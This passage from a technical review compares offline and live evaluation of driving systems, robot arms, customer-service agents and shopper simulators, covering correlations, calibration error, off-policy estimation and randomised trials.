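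Displacement error was a much worse predictor of driving scores. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between the two across seven systems, where −1 would be ideal, but the figures in their table give −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the lowest displacement error but the second-lowest driving score.

The strong NAVSIM result therefore suggests that recorded scenes can be useful when a test checks what would happen if a plan were followed. It doesn't support scoring agents by how closely they match people.

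Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with driving score, at 0.83, while the correlation for collision avoidance was only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which leaves little room to tell them apart, so the lower correlation doesn't show that safety matters less. Much of the contrast also depends on SafeDrive. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.67 for collision avoidance and 0.89 for progress.

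Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive fell in the ranking because it drives too cautiously and is penalized for being slow, but their data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score on NAVSIM, above both of the systems that overtook it. According to the paper, the version of Bench2Drive used for these results also reports slow driving separately and allows more time for each route. SafeDrive may still hesitate in traffic that reacts to it, but the published scores can't show whether it does.

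The comparison also mixes systems with different sensors, networks and training data. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one family of models received more data and computing power. This relation did not hold between families. The BrowserForge web agents showed a similar pattern. Training a model raised both its step accuracy and its live task success, but step accuracy misranked models of different kinds.

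### Action error and simulation for robot arms

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its actions. Researchers often score policies by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the policy's actions and those in recorded demonstrations. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) checked whether this error or a live test in simulation better predicted success on a real robot.

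The team built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, matched the colours and textures of the robot and objects, and tuned the simulated arm until it reproduced recorded movements. The policies had learned only from real robots. The table shows each measure's Pearson correlation with real success for six policies on three groups of tasks. A positive value means that policies that do better on the measure also tend to succeed more often on real robots.

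| Task group | Action error | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a drink can | 0.464 | 0.976 |
| Moving one object near another | 0.230 | 0.855 |
| Opening and closing drawers | 0.231 | 0.942 |
| Average | 0.308 | 0.924 |

Three of the six policies were versions of one model at different stages of training, one from the very start. As in the Playhouse, including such weak versions tends to raise any measure's correlation, so the poor result for action error is more striking.

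A correlation doesn't show how large the ranking mistakes are, so Li and colleagues introduced another measure. If a test ranks a policy with 70% real success below one with 30%, the mistake counts as 40 percentage points. They took the worst such mistake involving each policy and averaged the results. The average was 37.5 points for action error and 5.6 for simulation.

The simulation needed careful preparation. One policy, Octo-Base, never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. To check whether this sensitivity also occurred on the physical robot, the researchers covered its arm in gift wrap. As in the simulation, Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X.

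A later study, *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), found simulation less reliable. It compared six policies on real robots that opened drawers, moved a toy eggplant and folded cloth. Policies with lower action error tended to do worse on the real robots. SIMPLER predicted real performance better than action error did, but it badly underestimated one policy, Open-π₀. That policy often put the real eggplant in a sink but did very poorly in the simulated version. SIMPLER couldn't simulate the cloth.

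The team instead automated the real test. One model looks at the final camera image and judges whether the attempt succeeded, and another controls the robot as it puts the objects back. The results had an average correlation of 0.942 with tests run by people. During a 24-hour trial, the system completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. In a sample of 50 attempts, the system wrongly counted three as successes after the robot had failed to reset the scene. The motors also overheated after about eight hours, so the team added breaks.

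Some high correlations between simulation and reality are measured across tasks rather than across policies. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for one policy across a set of general tasks, which fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. These figures show how well the simulator identified the tasks that were hard for that policy, but not whether it would rank different policies correctly.

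### Scoring the decisive moments

The details of most of a robot's movement hardly affect the result, as with idle time in DeepMind's Playhouse. A gripper that carries a bottle across a table can take a high or low path, but it has to close around the bottle in the right place. Because carrying the bottle takes longer than grasping it, carrying produces most of the measured error, even though success depends on the grasp.

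Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, tested a score that measures action error only in the decisive parts of each recorded demonstration. An AI agent watches the demonstration and marks the intervals when the robot handles an object, works precisely near a target or does something risky. The score also allows for small differences in timing and averages overlapping predictions, as the robot's controller does in live use.

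The researchers compared 27 versions of robot policies on 49 simulated tasks. Lower error should go with higher success, so the ideal correlation is −1. Ordinary action error had a Spearman correlation of −0.61 with live success, compared with −0.87 for the new score. Restricting the ordinary score to the decisive intervals, without the other changes, changed its correlation to −0.78.

The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best policy, which the new score ranked first. Ordinary error was most misleading for five versions trained on different amounts of data. It ranked them almost exactly backwards, since versions with higher error tended to succeed more often (a correlation of +0.90). Huang and colleagues suggest that errors in irrelevant movements hid the differences that mattered.

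Developers often choose the saved copy of a model with the lowest error on unseen recordings. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on the weak link between action error and success, including the 2021 study behind robomimic, a benchmark for learning from human demonstrations. In their own simulations, however, ordinary action error perfectly ranked five versions of a policy that differed only in how long they had trained. Action error may therefore be reasonable for deciding when to stop training one policy but poor for choosing between different policies.

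The new score was less dependable on a real robot arm. Each real-world comparison included only four policies, so the correlation changes a lot if two of them swap ranks. In two of the four tasks, different people recorded the test demonstrations and the training data, and the scores became less consistent. For unplugging a device in an unfamiliar setting, both scores had a correlation of +0.40, when it should have been negative. A policy that has learned one person's style can look inaccurate when it is compared with another person's equally good style.

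Scoring only the decisive moments can't solve this problem, because it still counts an equally good grasp from another angle as an error. Huang and colleagues also say the method suits short tasks better than long ones that require planning or memory.

### Estimating success from logs

Off-policy evaluation uses logs to estimate how often a new agent would succeed, instead of counting how often it matches the logged actions. The logs must record what happened after each action, including failures.

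Suppose a robot tried to pick up a mug 100 times. It grasped the rim 60 times and succeeded 30 times, and it grasped the handle 40 times and succeeded 36 times, for an overall success rate of 66%. A new policy would choose the rim 10% of the time and the handle 90% of the time. It would match the logged choice in 42% of attempts (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), whereas the old policy, if run again, would match its own log 52% of the time. The old policy would therefore score higher on a matching test.

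A standard off-policy method, called importance sampling, gives each logged attempt a weight:

estimated success = (1 ÷ n) × Σ Rᵢ × wᵢ

Here n is the number of attempts, and Rᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed. The weight wᵢ is the new policy's probability of taking the logged actions divided by the old policy's probability of taking them. A rim grasp has a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 1/6, and a handle grasp has 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. The estimate is (30 × 1/6 + 36 × 2.25) ÷ 100, or 86%, which correctly puts the new policy ahead without running it on the robot.

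The method becomes unreliable over many steps because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each logged action in a 20-step session, that session gets a weight of more than a million (2²⁰) and can determine the whole estimate. Some methods avoid this by training a model on the logs to predict which actions lead to success, but the model's predictions may be wrong for actions that are rare in the logs. Huang and colleagues note that developers often need only the right ranking, and that some recent methods estimate the ranking directly.

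Ordinary human demonstrations are poorly suited to importance sampling. They rarely record how likely the person was to act differently, and researchers usually keep only the successful ones. If every logged attempt succeeded, the estimated success rate would equal the average importance weight. That average tends toward 1 for any policy whose actions all appear in the logs, so both good and bad policies would get an estimate of about 100%.

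## Customer service agents tested with simulated and real people

How a customer responds depends on what the agent has just said, and the customer can also misread a reply, lose patience or change the request. Researchers test customer service agents on recorded conversations, with programs that play the customer, and with people. A few studies have tested the same systems in more than one of these ways, and one company has compared a score based on its human staff's past answers with the results of a randomised trial on its customers.

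### Scoring replies against recorded conversations

In a test based on recorded data, the system produces the next reply or action at each point in a recorded conversation between two people, and no user reacts to it. If the human assistant asked for the dates of a hotel stay and the system asks for a price limit instead, the customer's next message still gives the dates.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2020) call this corpus-based evaluation in *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation*. It can't test recovery from errors, so they see it as a way to monitor day-to-day progress and say developers need to test a system with people before putting it into use.

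The collection they use is MultiWOZ, about 10,400 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. It has three common scores:

- Inform is the share of conversations in which the system offers a suitable hotel, restaurant or train.
- Success is the share in which it also supplies every detail the customer asks for, such as a phone number.
- BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the system's replies also occur in the recorded replies.

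Researchers often combine them:

combined score = (Inform + Success) ÷ 2 + BLEU

The Inform and Success metrics don't depend on wording, so they are more lenient than action matching. BLEU heavily penalises valid alternative wordings. For example, "Shall I make a booking?" and "Would you like me to reserve it?" make the same offer but have no words in common.

### Booking systems with a simulator and with people

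In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built 16 booking systems from published components. They scored the components on MultiWOZ recordings, tested the complete systems with a simulated customer, and then tested five of them with people.

Their simulator predates the use of large language models for this purpose. It follows hand-written rules to work through a list of requirements and picks its sentences from a stock of examples. A conversation succeeds if, within 20 turns, the system answers every request for information and offers something that meets every requirement.

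Four of the systems differed only in the tracker, the component that keeps a list of what the customer wants. Accuracy on the recordings is the share of turns where the tracker's whole list is correct.

| Tracker | Accuracy on recordings (%) | Success with the simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.8 | 17.3 |
| TRADE | 48.6 | 22.4 |
| SUMBT | 46.7 | 27.8 |
| MDBT | 15.6 | 18.8 |

In four of the six pairs, the system that scores lower on the recordings succeeds more often in conversation. SUMBT is two points less accurate than TRADE on the recordings but succeeds 5.4 points more often in conversation. With 1,000 customer goals, the 5.4-point lead is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Takanobu and colleagues suspect that errors in the recordings' labels partly explain the mismatch.

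The component that writes the replies produced a larger reversal. A neural network called SCLSTM had a BLEU score of 51.6, while a simple program that copied suitable sentences from the recordings scored 33.1. Otherwise identical systems had a success rate of 43.0% with the network and 80.9% with the copying program. The simulator may have exaggerated this difference, because it was trained to interpret replies using the same recordings that supplied the copied sentences.

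For the human test, the researchers hired 100 online workers per system, who tried to reach an assigned goal and then judged whether they had succeeded.

| System | Design | Success with the simulator (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate components, mostly rules | 80.9 | 62 |
| 16 | One network for everything | 48.5 | 23 |
| 11 | Rule-based tracker, learned replies | 47.7 | 23 |
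| 13 | SUMBT tracker, learned replies | 40.4 | 14 |
| 6 | SUMBT tracker, rules and copied replies | 27.8 | 27 |

The Pearson correlation between the two success rates is 0.84, but without System 1 it is −0.30 across the remaining four systems. Three of the ten pairs of systems rank in a different order with people than with the simulator, all because System 6 came last with the simulator and second with people.

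Systems 6 and 13 share a tracker and differ only in how they choose and write replies. System 13 led System 6 by almost 13 points with the simulator but trailed it by 13 points with people. The second gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so the reversal is probably real. Takanobu and colleagues think that systems do worse with people because the systems and the simulator learned from the same limited set of conversations, while people phrase things in many other ways. System 13's score may have fallen more because its reply component uses the customer's words directly, whereas the rules in System 6 use only the tracker's list.

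The tests differed in who judged success as well as in who played the customer. A program judged success with the simulator, while the workers judged it themselves. Even so, the results support using a simulator to find a system that is far better than the rest, but they give little reason to trust its ranking of systems that are closer together.

Takanobu and colleagues are more positive. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 between simulated and human results and consider the simulator a valid substitute early in development. But they calculated a correlation for each system separately, so the figures appear to show how far the same goals were difficult in both tests, not whether the simulator ranks systems correctly.

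The difference between two systems can also be smaller on recordings than with people. System 16 uses a network called DAMD, which has a Success score of 60.4% on MultiWOZ recordings. Gao and colleagues report 72.9% for SOLOIST, a system with much broader training. In separate tests on similar tasks, people succeeded 91.7% of the time with SOLOIST and 23% of the time with System 16. The two human tests took place under different conditions, so the exact difference means little, but it is far larger than the 12.5 points on the recordings.

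### Recorded and live chat at DSTC9

The ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9) included both a test on recorded conversations and a test with real users. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. The systems made general conversation about topics such as music and games, so there was no task success to measure.

In the recorded part, 33 entries wrote the next reply in conversations between two people, and paid raters scored the replies. Similarity to the recorded reply predicted the ratings poorly. Two similarity measures, METEOR and BERTscore, had Spearman correlations of 0.23 and 0.22 with the ratings, too low to rule out chance. One of the three entries that tied for first had a METEOR score of 6.8, while the entry with the highest METEOR score, 16.0, came eleventh.

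For the live part, the organisers recruited unpaid users through Facebook advertisements to chat with 11 systems, including two baselines. Paid raters then scored 2,960 of the conversations. They judged whole conversations rather than single replies, so they answered different questions from those in the recorded part.

Two systems from the same team appear in both sets of results. They were among three that tied for first in the recorded part, and came first and second in the live part. The results don't link the other entries across the two parts, so the challenge can't show how well the recorded ranking predicted the live one. Mehri and colleagues note that the live scores are more spread out and conclude that live tests reveal more about a system. That is plausible, but the spread is weak evidence because the two parts had different entrants and the live part included a weak baseline.

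The unpaid users could leave whenever they liked, and they had longer conversations with the systems that raters preferred. The correlation between average length and rating was 0.94. Conversation length wouldn't work as a measure of quality in customer service, where a long conversation often means something has gone wrong.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

A retail task in τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer, works as follows:

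1. The simulated customer receives a brief that the agent can't see. It might be to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, have the difference put on a gift card, and find out how much money will come back.
2. The agent receives the shop's policies and a set of tools for reading and changing its order database.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct version and searches the agent's messages for the required information, such as the refund amount.

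The agent can ask questions and look up records in any order, so the test accepts different ways of reaching the right result. The test is stricter about the result itself, and it checks for required information by searching for exact text.

If the simulated customer states every detail in its first message, the agent never has to find out what is missing. Two 2026 studies measured this effect by giving the briefs to people.

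### Measuring calibration

An agent can have the same average success rate with simulated and real customers even if the simulator is wrong about individual tasks. Both studies therefore group tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is that level's share of the tasks or conversations.

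Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated customers, the agent succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With real people, it succeeds at 70% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. A developer who relied on the simulator would put too much work into the hard tasks and too little into the easy ones.

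### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, making 18 in total. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, close to its 50% average with the simulated customer. The calibration error was much larger than this gap, at 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

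Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's success rate. If the true success rates of tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs will succeed about 14% of the time in later runs, and those with five successes about 86%. Under that assumption, even a simulator that behaved exactly like the participants would have a calibration error of about 9 points. The gaps at the two levels above are too large for this to explain fully, though each level contains only three tasks.

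The difference between groups of participants is more secure, because all the groups did the same tasks.

| US participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |

The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The study recruited only White speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Among adults under 35, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2% and did not differ significantly.

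A single simulated customer can't reveal differences like these. When the researchers gave the simulator a name and city from each country, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

### Thirty-one simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues had three people attempt each of the 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same agent with 31 language models as the customer. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with four models built to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following the briefs.

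The simulated customers were more cooperative than real people and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. It was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode. That didn't work at first, so the person had to try again with a username and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and finished in three turns.

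The study's User-Sim Index averages six scores, each out of 100, for how closely a simulator resembles people. Four cover conversation: style, how information is shared, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two are calibration (100 minus the calibration error in points) and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

Each conversation score is itself an average over several kinds of behaviour. If a behaviour occurs at rate m in the simulator's messages and h in people's, its score is

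100 × 2 × min(m, h) ÷ (m + h)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

| Customer | Average of the four conversation scores | Calibration error (points) | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 91.7 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.3 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

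Simulators that talked more like people weren't noticeably better at predicting when the agent would succeed. Across the 31 simulators, the Spearman correlation between humanlike conversation and good calibration was only 0.13, indistinguishable from zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest conversation scores but the smallest calibration error. Humanlike behaviour matters when the aim is to predict what individual shoppers will do, but a high User-Sim Index doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of an agent's success rate.

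Claude 3.7 Sonnet ties with people on calibration partly because of how the error was measured. The simulators' success rates are averages over three runs, while each group of people attempted each task only once, so chance inflates the error between groups of people.

Instructing a simulator to be less cooperative didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

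In both 2026 studies, people tested only one agent, so the results show that simulated customers can give the wrong success rate, but not that they rank agents wrongly. A simulator that added 14 points to every agent's score would still rank them correctly. Takanobu and colleagues did test rankings, but on systems and a simulator that are now very old. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

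### What counts as success with a real customer

A program can check the database, but the customer may judge the result differently. If a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, an agent that refuses and explains why leaves the database in the correct state, but the customer may still be annoyed. An agent that promises the refund and never records it leaves the customer happy until they find out.

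Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often disagreed with the results of τ-bench's automatic check. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The association between the two verdicts was 0.17 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

Neither the automatic check's verdict nor the participants' is clearly the right one. The automatic check can reject a result that would satisfy the customer, and later audits found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring. But participants could overlook an agent's mistake, even though the interface showed them its tool calls. A pass can also cover different outcomes, since 81% of the conversations passed in which participants said the agent had explained why policy ruled out their request.

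The survey also asked whether participants would use the agent again for a similar problem. Their answers were almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed the automatic check. A language model can't easily replace people in making this judgement. GPT-5.1 rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than people did on a five-point scale, though it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task was complete.

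People who say they would come back may not do so, and the participants in both studies were paid to play an assigned customer. They could also fail in ways that a real customer can't. One brief in Seshadri and colleagues' study requires the customer to ask about all the available skateboards and choose the most expensive. A participant who chose a cheaper one would fail the database check, even though a real customer is free to buy whichever skateboard they prefer.

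Such mistakes may be common. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the participant alone in 62% of them and the agent alone in 24%. With simulated customers, they blamed the customer in 40% and the agent in 49%. Real customers also make some of the participants' mistakes, such as giving incomplete information, and a good agent should handle them. Other mistakes are departures from the study's brief, which real customers wouldn't have.

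Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to judge how well participants had played their roles, and kept only the conversations that passed. This removed some of the variety in people's behaviour.

### Evidence from deployed services

A company can test agents on real customers, who bring their own problems, by randomly assigning them to different agents. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial at the technology company T-Tech, whose agents answered questions about a referral programme that pays customers for inviting friends.

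The team wanted to know whether agents that answered more like the company's human operators would resolve more conversations by themselves. It built templates from operators' answers to common situations, and a language model judged how well an agent's replies matched them in content and presentation. A version of the agent rewarded during training for matching the templates won 74.2% of its comparisons with a version that wasn't, excluding ties.

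It did worse in a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers split between five systems, closing 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the other version. With about 3,800 customers for each version, the difference is more than six standard errors. Expert reviewers also found critical errors in 2.8% of its sampled conversations, compared with 0.9% for the other.

This is a clear ranking reversal with real customers, but it concerns agreement with typical operator answers, not exact matches with individual replies. The trial compared whole agents, so it doesn't prove that imitating operators' style caused the lower automation. In offline tests, a model judge also found unsupported claims or broken rules in 23.5% of the template-trained version's answers, compared with 8.6% of the other version's.

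Operators' replies were also unreliable as reference answers because operators could see records that the agent couldn't. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 operator replies against the agent's knowledge base and tools, and found full support for only 74.8% of them. For example, an operator who can see the payment record may correctly tell a customer that a bonus will arrive on Friday, but an agent that learns to say this without access to the record is guessing. The team rewrote operator replies to remove unsupported claims. An agent trained on the rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on another model's answers.

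The team chose the version with the higher automation rate and compared it with T-Tech's existing bot for eight days. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Some of these conversations may have ended because the customer gave up, so the team also measured the share of people who made contact again within 48 hours, a sign that their problem may not have been solved. That share fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

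T-Tech also used action matching to evaluate an agent that operates its support software. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logs of operators' clicks, form entries and messages. It matched 65.5% of the recorded actions, while the best general-purpose model they tried matched 32.9%.

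The team then let the model suggest actions to operators, who could accept or correct them. Operators accepted 87% of its clicks but only 51% of its messages to customers. The team studied 9,370 rejections and attributed 37.2% to operators' preferences or optional steps rather than errors by the model.

The corrections worked much like DAgger, a training method in which an expert labels the situations an agent gets into. Adding 40,000 corrections to the training data raised the model's accuracy from 14.9% to 25.7% on cases that operators had corrected. Its accuracy on ordinary logs stayed at about 71%, so a test on those logs alone would not have shown the improvement.

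In a randomised test with about 15,500 customers per group, the system reduced operators' active time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in solution quality. It completed 45% of sessions without an operator. The test doesn't show that action matching predicts live success, because it compared one trained system with unassisted operators. A second model checked the agent's important actions and passed doubtful ones to a person, so step accuracy understates the live system's reliability.

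In other companies' reports, offline tests matched live results to varying degrees. *COTA* (2018) describes a tool that suggests problem categories and reply templates to support staff. Its accuracy was consistent offline and live, and it cut handling time by about 10% in a randomised test. Staff still made every decision, so the tool's mistakes had less chance to accumulate. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) reports that offline tests of Microsoft's virtual agent only approximated some live measures and missed others. Microsoft used live trials to decide which versions to put into general use.

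An offline result can also carry over to live use without having the expected effect. When researchers replayed past sessions in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a new assistant offered to connect users to a person less often. In a live trial with about 2,700 users, such offers also fell, from 9.6% to 2.5% of replies. But the share of users' requests that reached a person hardly changed, at 8.6% before and 8.2% after. Fewer transfers wouldn't always have been an improvement, either. *CARE* (2026), which describes a process for updating customer service agents, treats an appropriate transfer as a correct outcome and uses customer satisfaction as its main live measure.

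*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) has the most encouraging result. It used past conversations with an assistant to predict how changes to the assistant would affect users' engagement, then checked the predictions against eight live randomised trials. Across 113 comparisons from these trials, the predictions had an F1 score of 81.1% and never got the direction of a change wrong. However, the method doesn't measure agreement with human decisions. Comparisons from the same trial are also likely to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 113 independent comparisons would.

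## Simulating shoppers: when matching the human decision is the goal

Some agents are meant to behave as people would. A shop might test a new page layout on simulated shoppers first, to see whether it would make customers leave. For such a simulator, the right action is the one the person took. A different action is a mistake, even if it leads to a better purchase or completes one that the real shopper gave up on. In one collection of Amazon sessions, 86% ended without a purchase, so an agent that always bought something would get most of the endings wrong.

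### Predicting the next action on Amazon

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced that collection, called ShopCART. It contains 31,865 sessions and 230,965 actions by 3,526 customers who had agreed to data collection. Each session starts with a search and ends when the customer clicks to buy or closes the browser window.

At every step after the first, the model receives the session so far and a simplified version of the page's code, without product images. It then predicts a click, a search or an exit. A prediction counts as correct only if its action type, target and any search text exactly match the recording. The researchers average accuracy within each session and then across sessions.

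They also test whether models can predict the final action of a session from everything before it. The score is the F1 of the model's purchase predictions, which combines precision and recall.

| Model | Next-action accuracy (%) | Purchase F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.7 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16.7 | 26.9 |
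| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with reasoning | 17.3 | 33.9 |

The prompted models received only instructions, while the fine-tuned ones learned from other customers' sessions. For the last row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible reason for each recorded action, and the fine-tuned model learned to give a reason before acting. Training on these reasons raised purchase F1 for all six fine-tuned models but lowered next-action accuracy for two.

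The prompted models predicted purchases very poorly. If purchases are as common in the test sessions as in the whole collection, a program that always predicted a purchase would have an F1 of about 24%, higher than any prompted model's.

People searched 2.8 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter. Prompted models tended to keep their first search, use filters and buy too often. After one shopper searched for "disney gift", the fine-tuned Qwen model correctly predicted a new search for "disney gift card", while Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that models buy too often because developers train and test them on completing tasks. If so, training a model to be a good shopping assistant can make it worse at simulating shoppers.

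### Personas and training for matches

For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected fewer sessions but learned more about each shopper. For four weeks, 51 Amazon customers shopped normally with a browser extension that recorded their actions and occasionally asked for their reasons. The researchers also surveyed them about their background, personality and shopping habits to create a description of each person, called a persona. The filtered dataset has 527 sessions and 5,856 actions. The extension didn't record checkout pages, so the researchers inferred purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now".

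GPT-4.1 did best of the four prompted models, matching 21.5% of actions with the persona and 22.1% without it. Personas helped more when the model was trained with them. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on OPeRA sessions, then used reinforcement learning to reward exact matches.

| Persona given to the model | Next-action accuracy (%) | Session-outcome F1 (%) |
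|---|---|---|
| The shopper's own | 39.6 | 79.5 |
| None | 37.8 | 59.7 |
| Another shopper's | 28.9 | 48.4 |

The persona made little difference to the average action but a large difference to predicting whether the person would buy or leave. (The outcome F1 here covers both endings, so it isn't comparable with the purchase F1 for ShopCART.)

Without the fine-tuning stage, reinforcement learning raised next-action accuracy from 7.3% to 24.7%, but the model never predicted that a shopper would leave. Exits made up only 4% of the test actions, so missing them lowered its accuracy only slightly.

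A model can also raise its score by predicting too many exits. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a larger set of Amazon sessions, with extra reward for getting difficult clicks and searches right. Its 3-billion-parameter model matched 27.7% of actions, compared with 16.8% after fine-tuning alone. The results for each type of action imply that about 80% of this gain came from predicting exits correctly. A model one sixth the size also scored 27.7%, mainly because it predicted 97% of the exits. Exits made up about 27% of the test actions, so a program that always predicted an exit would have scored almost as well as either model.

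### The ceiling set by human variation

As with the two equally good buttons described earlier, if shoppers in identical situations split 60 to 40 between two items, the best single guess is right 60% of the time. In general,

highest possible accuracy = average, over all situations, of the most common action's share

If shoppers split 60–40 between two actions at each of seven steps, always predicting the more common action would match a whole session only about 3% of the time (0.6⁷).

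The ceiling also depends on what information the simulator is given. Suppose the 60% are bargain hunters who always click the cheaper item, and the other 40% always click a favourite brand. A simulator given each shopper's habits could then be right every time. The table compares four simulators of these shoppers. The last column assumes each one samples actions from its own probabilities.

| Simulator | Top-choice accuracy | Average log probability | Simulated clicks on the cheaper item |
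|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the cheaper item 99% for everyone | 60% | −1.85 | 99% |
| Gives the cheaper item 60% for everyone | 60% | −0.67 | 60% |
| Gives every shopper's real choice 90% | 100% | −0.11 | 58% |
| Gives the real choice 90% for a third of bargain hunters and 10% for everyone else | 20% | −1.86 | 58% |

The first two simulators have the same top-choice accuracy, although the first would lead the shop to think almost nobody wants the brand. The last two produce the same overall frequencies, although the fourth is wrong about most individuals. Log probability penalises both faults. Its expected value is highest when a simulator outputs the true probabilities given its information about the shopper.

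This property of log probability is a drawback when judging an agent that books hotels but an advantage when judging a simulator, because the simulator should reproduce the 60–40 split.

Zhang and colleagues say they aim to learn the tendencies of real shoppers rather than a single correct action, yet their main score counts exact matches. Lu and colleagues suggest giving credit for searches with the same intent, giving more weight to decisive actions such as purchases, and comparing overall frequencies. It is hard to judge whether 17% or 40% is a good score without an estimate of the highest score a model could achieve. Researchers could estimate this by asking many similar shoppers to continue the same recorded session.

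### Matching individuals or the population

A shop that wants to compare two page layouts may need only the overall frequencies. *PAARS* (2025) points out that simulated shoppers can correctly predict which version will win a randomised trial even if they match individuals poorly, as long as they match the group well enough. Predicting what a particular customer will do requires individual accuracy too.

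GPT-4.1's results on OPeRA show that a model can predict roughly the right number of exits but get their timing wrong. It predicted 29 exits, compared with 40 real ones, but missed 35 of the real exits, so at least 24 of its 29 predictions came at the wrong moment.

*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) found a similar gap in simulations of office workers. On all 13 measures that compared distributions of behaviour, the error was smaller when the researchers averaged people together before comparing them with the simulation. A simulator can therefore produce a realistic average day while getting individual routines wrong.

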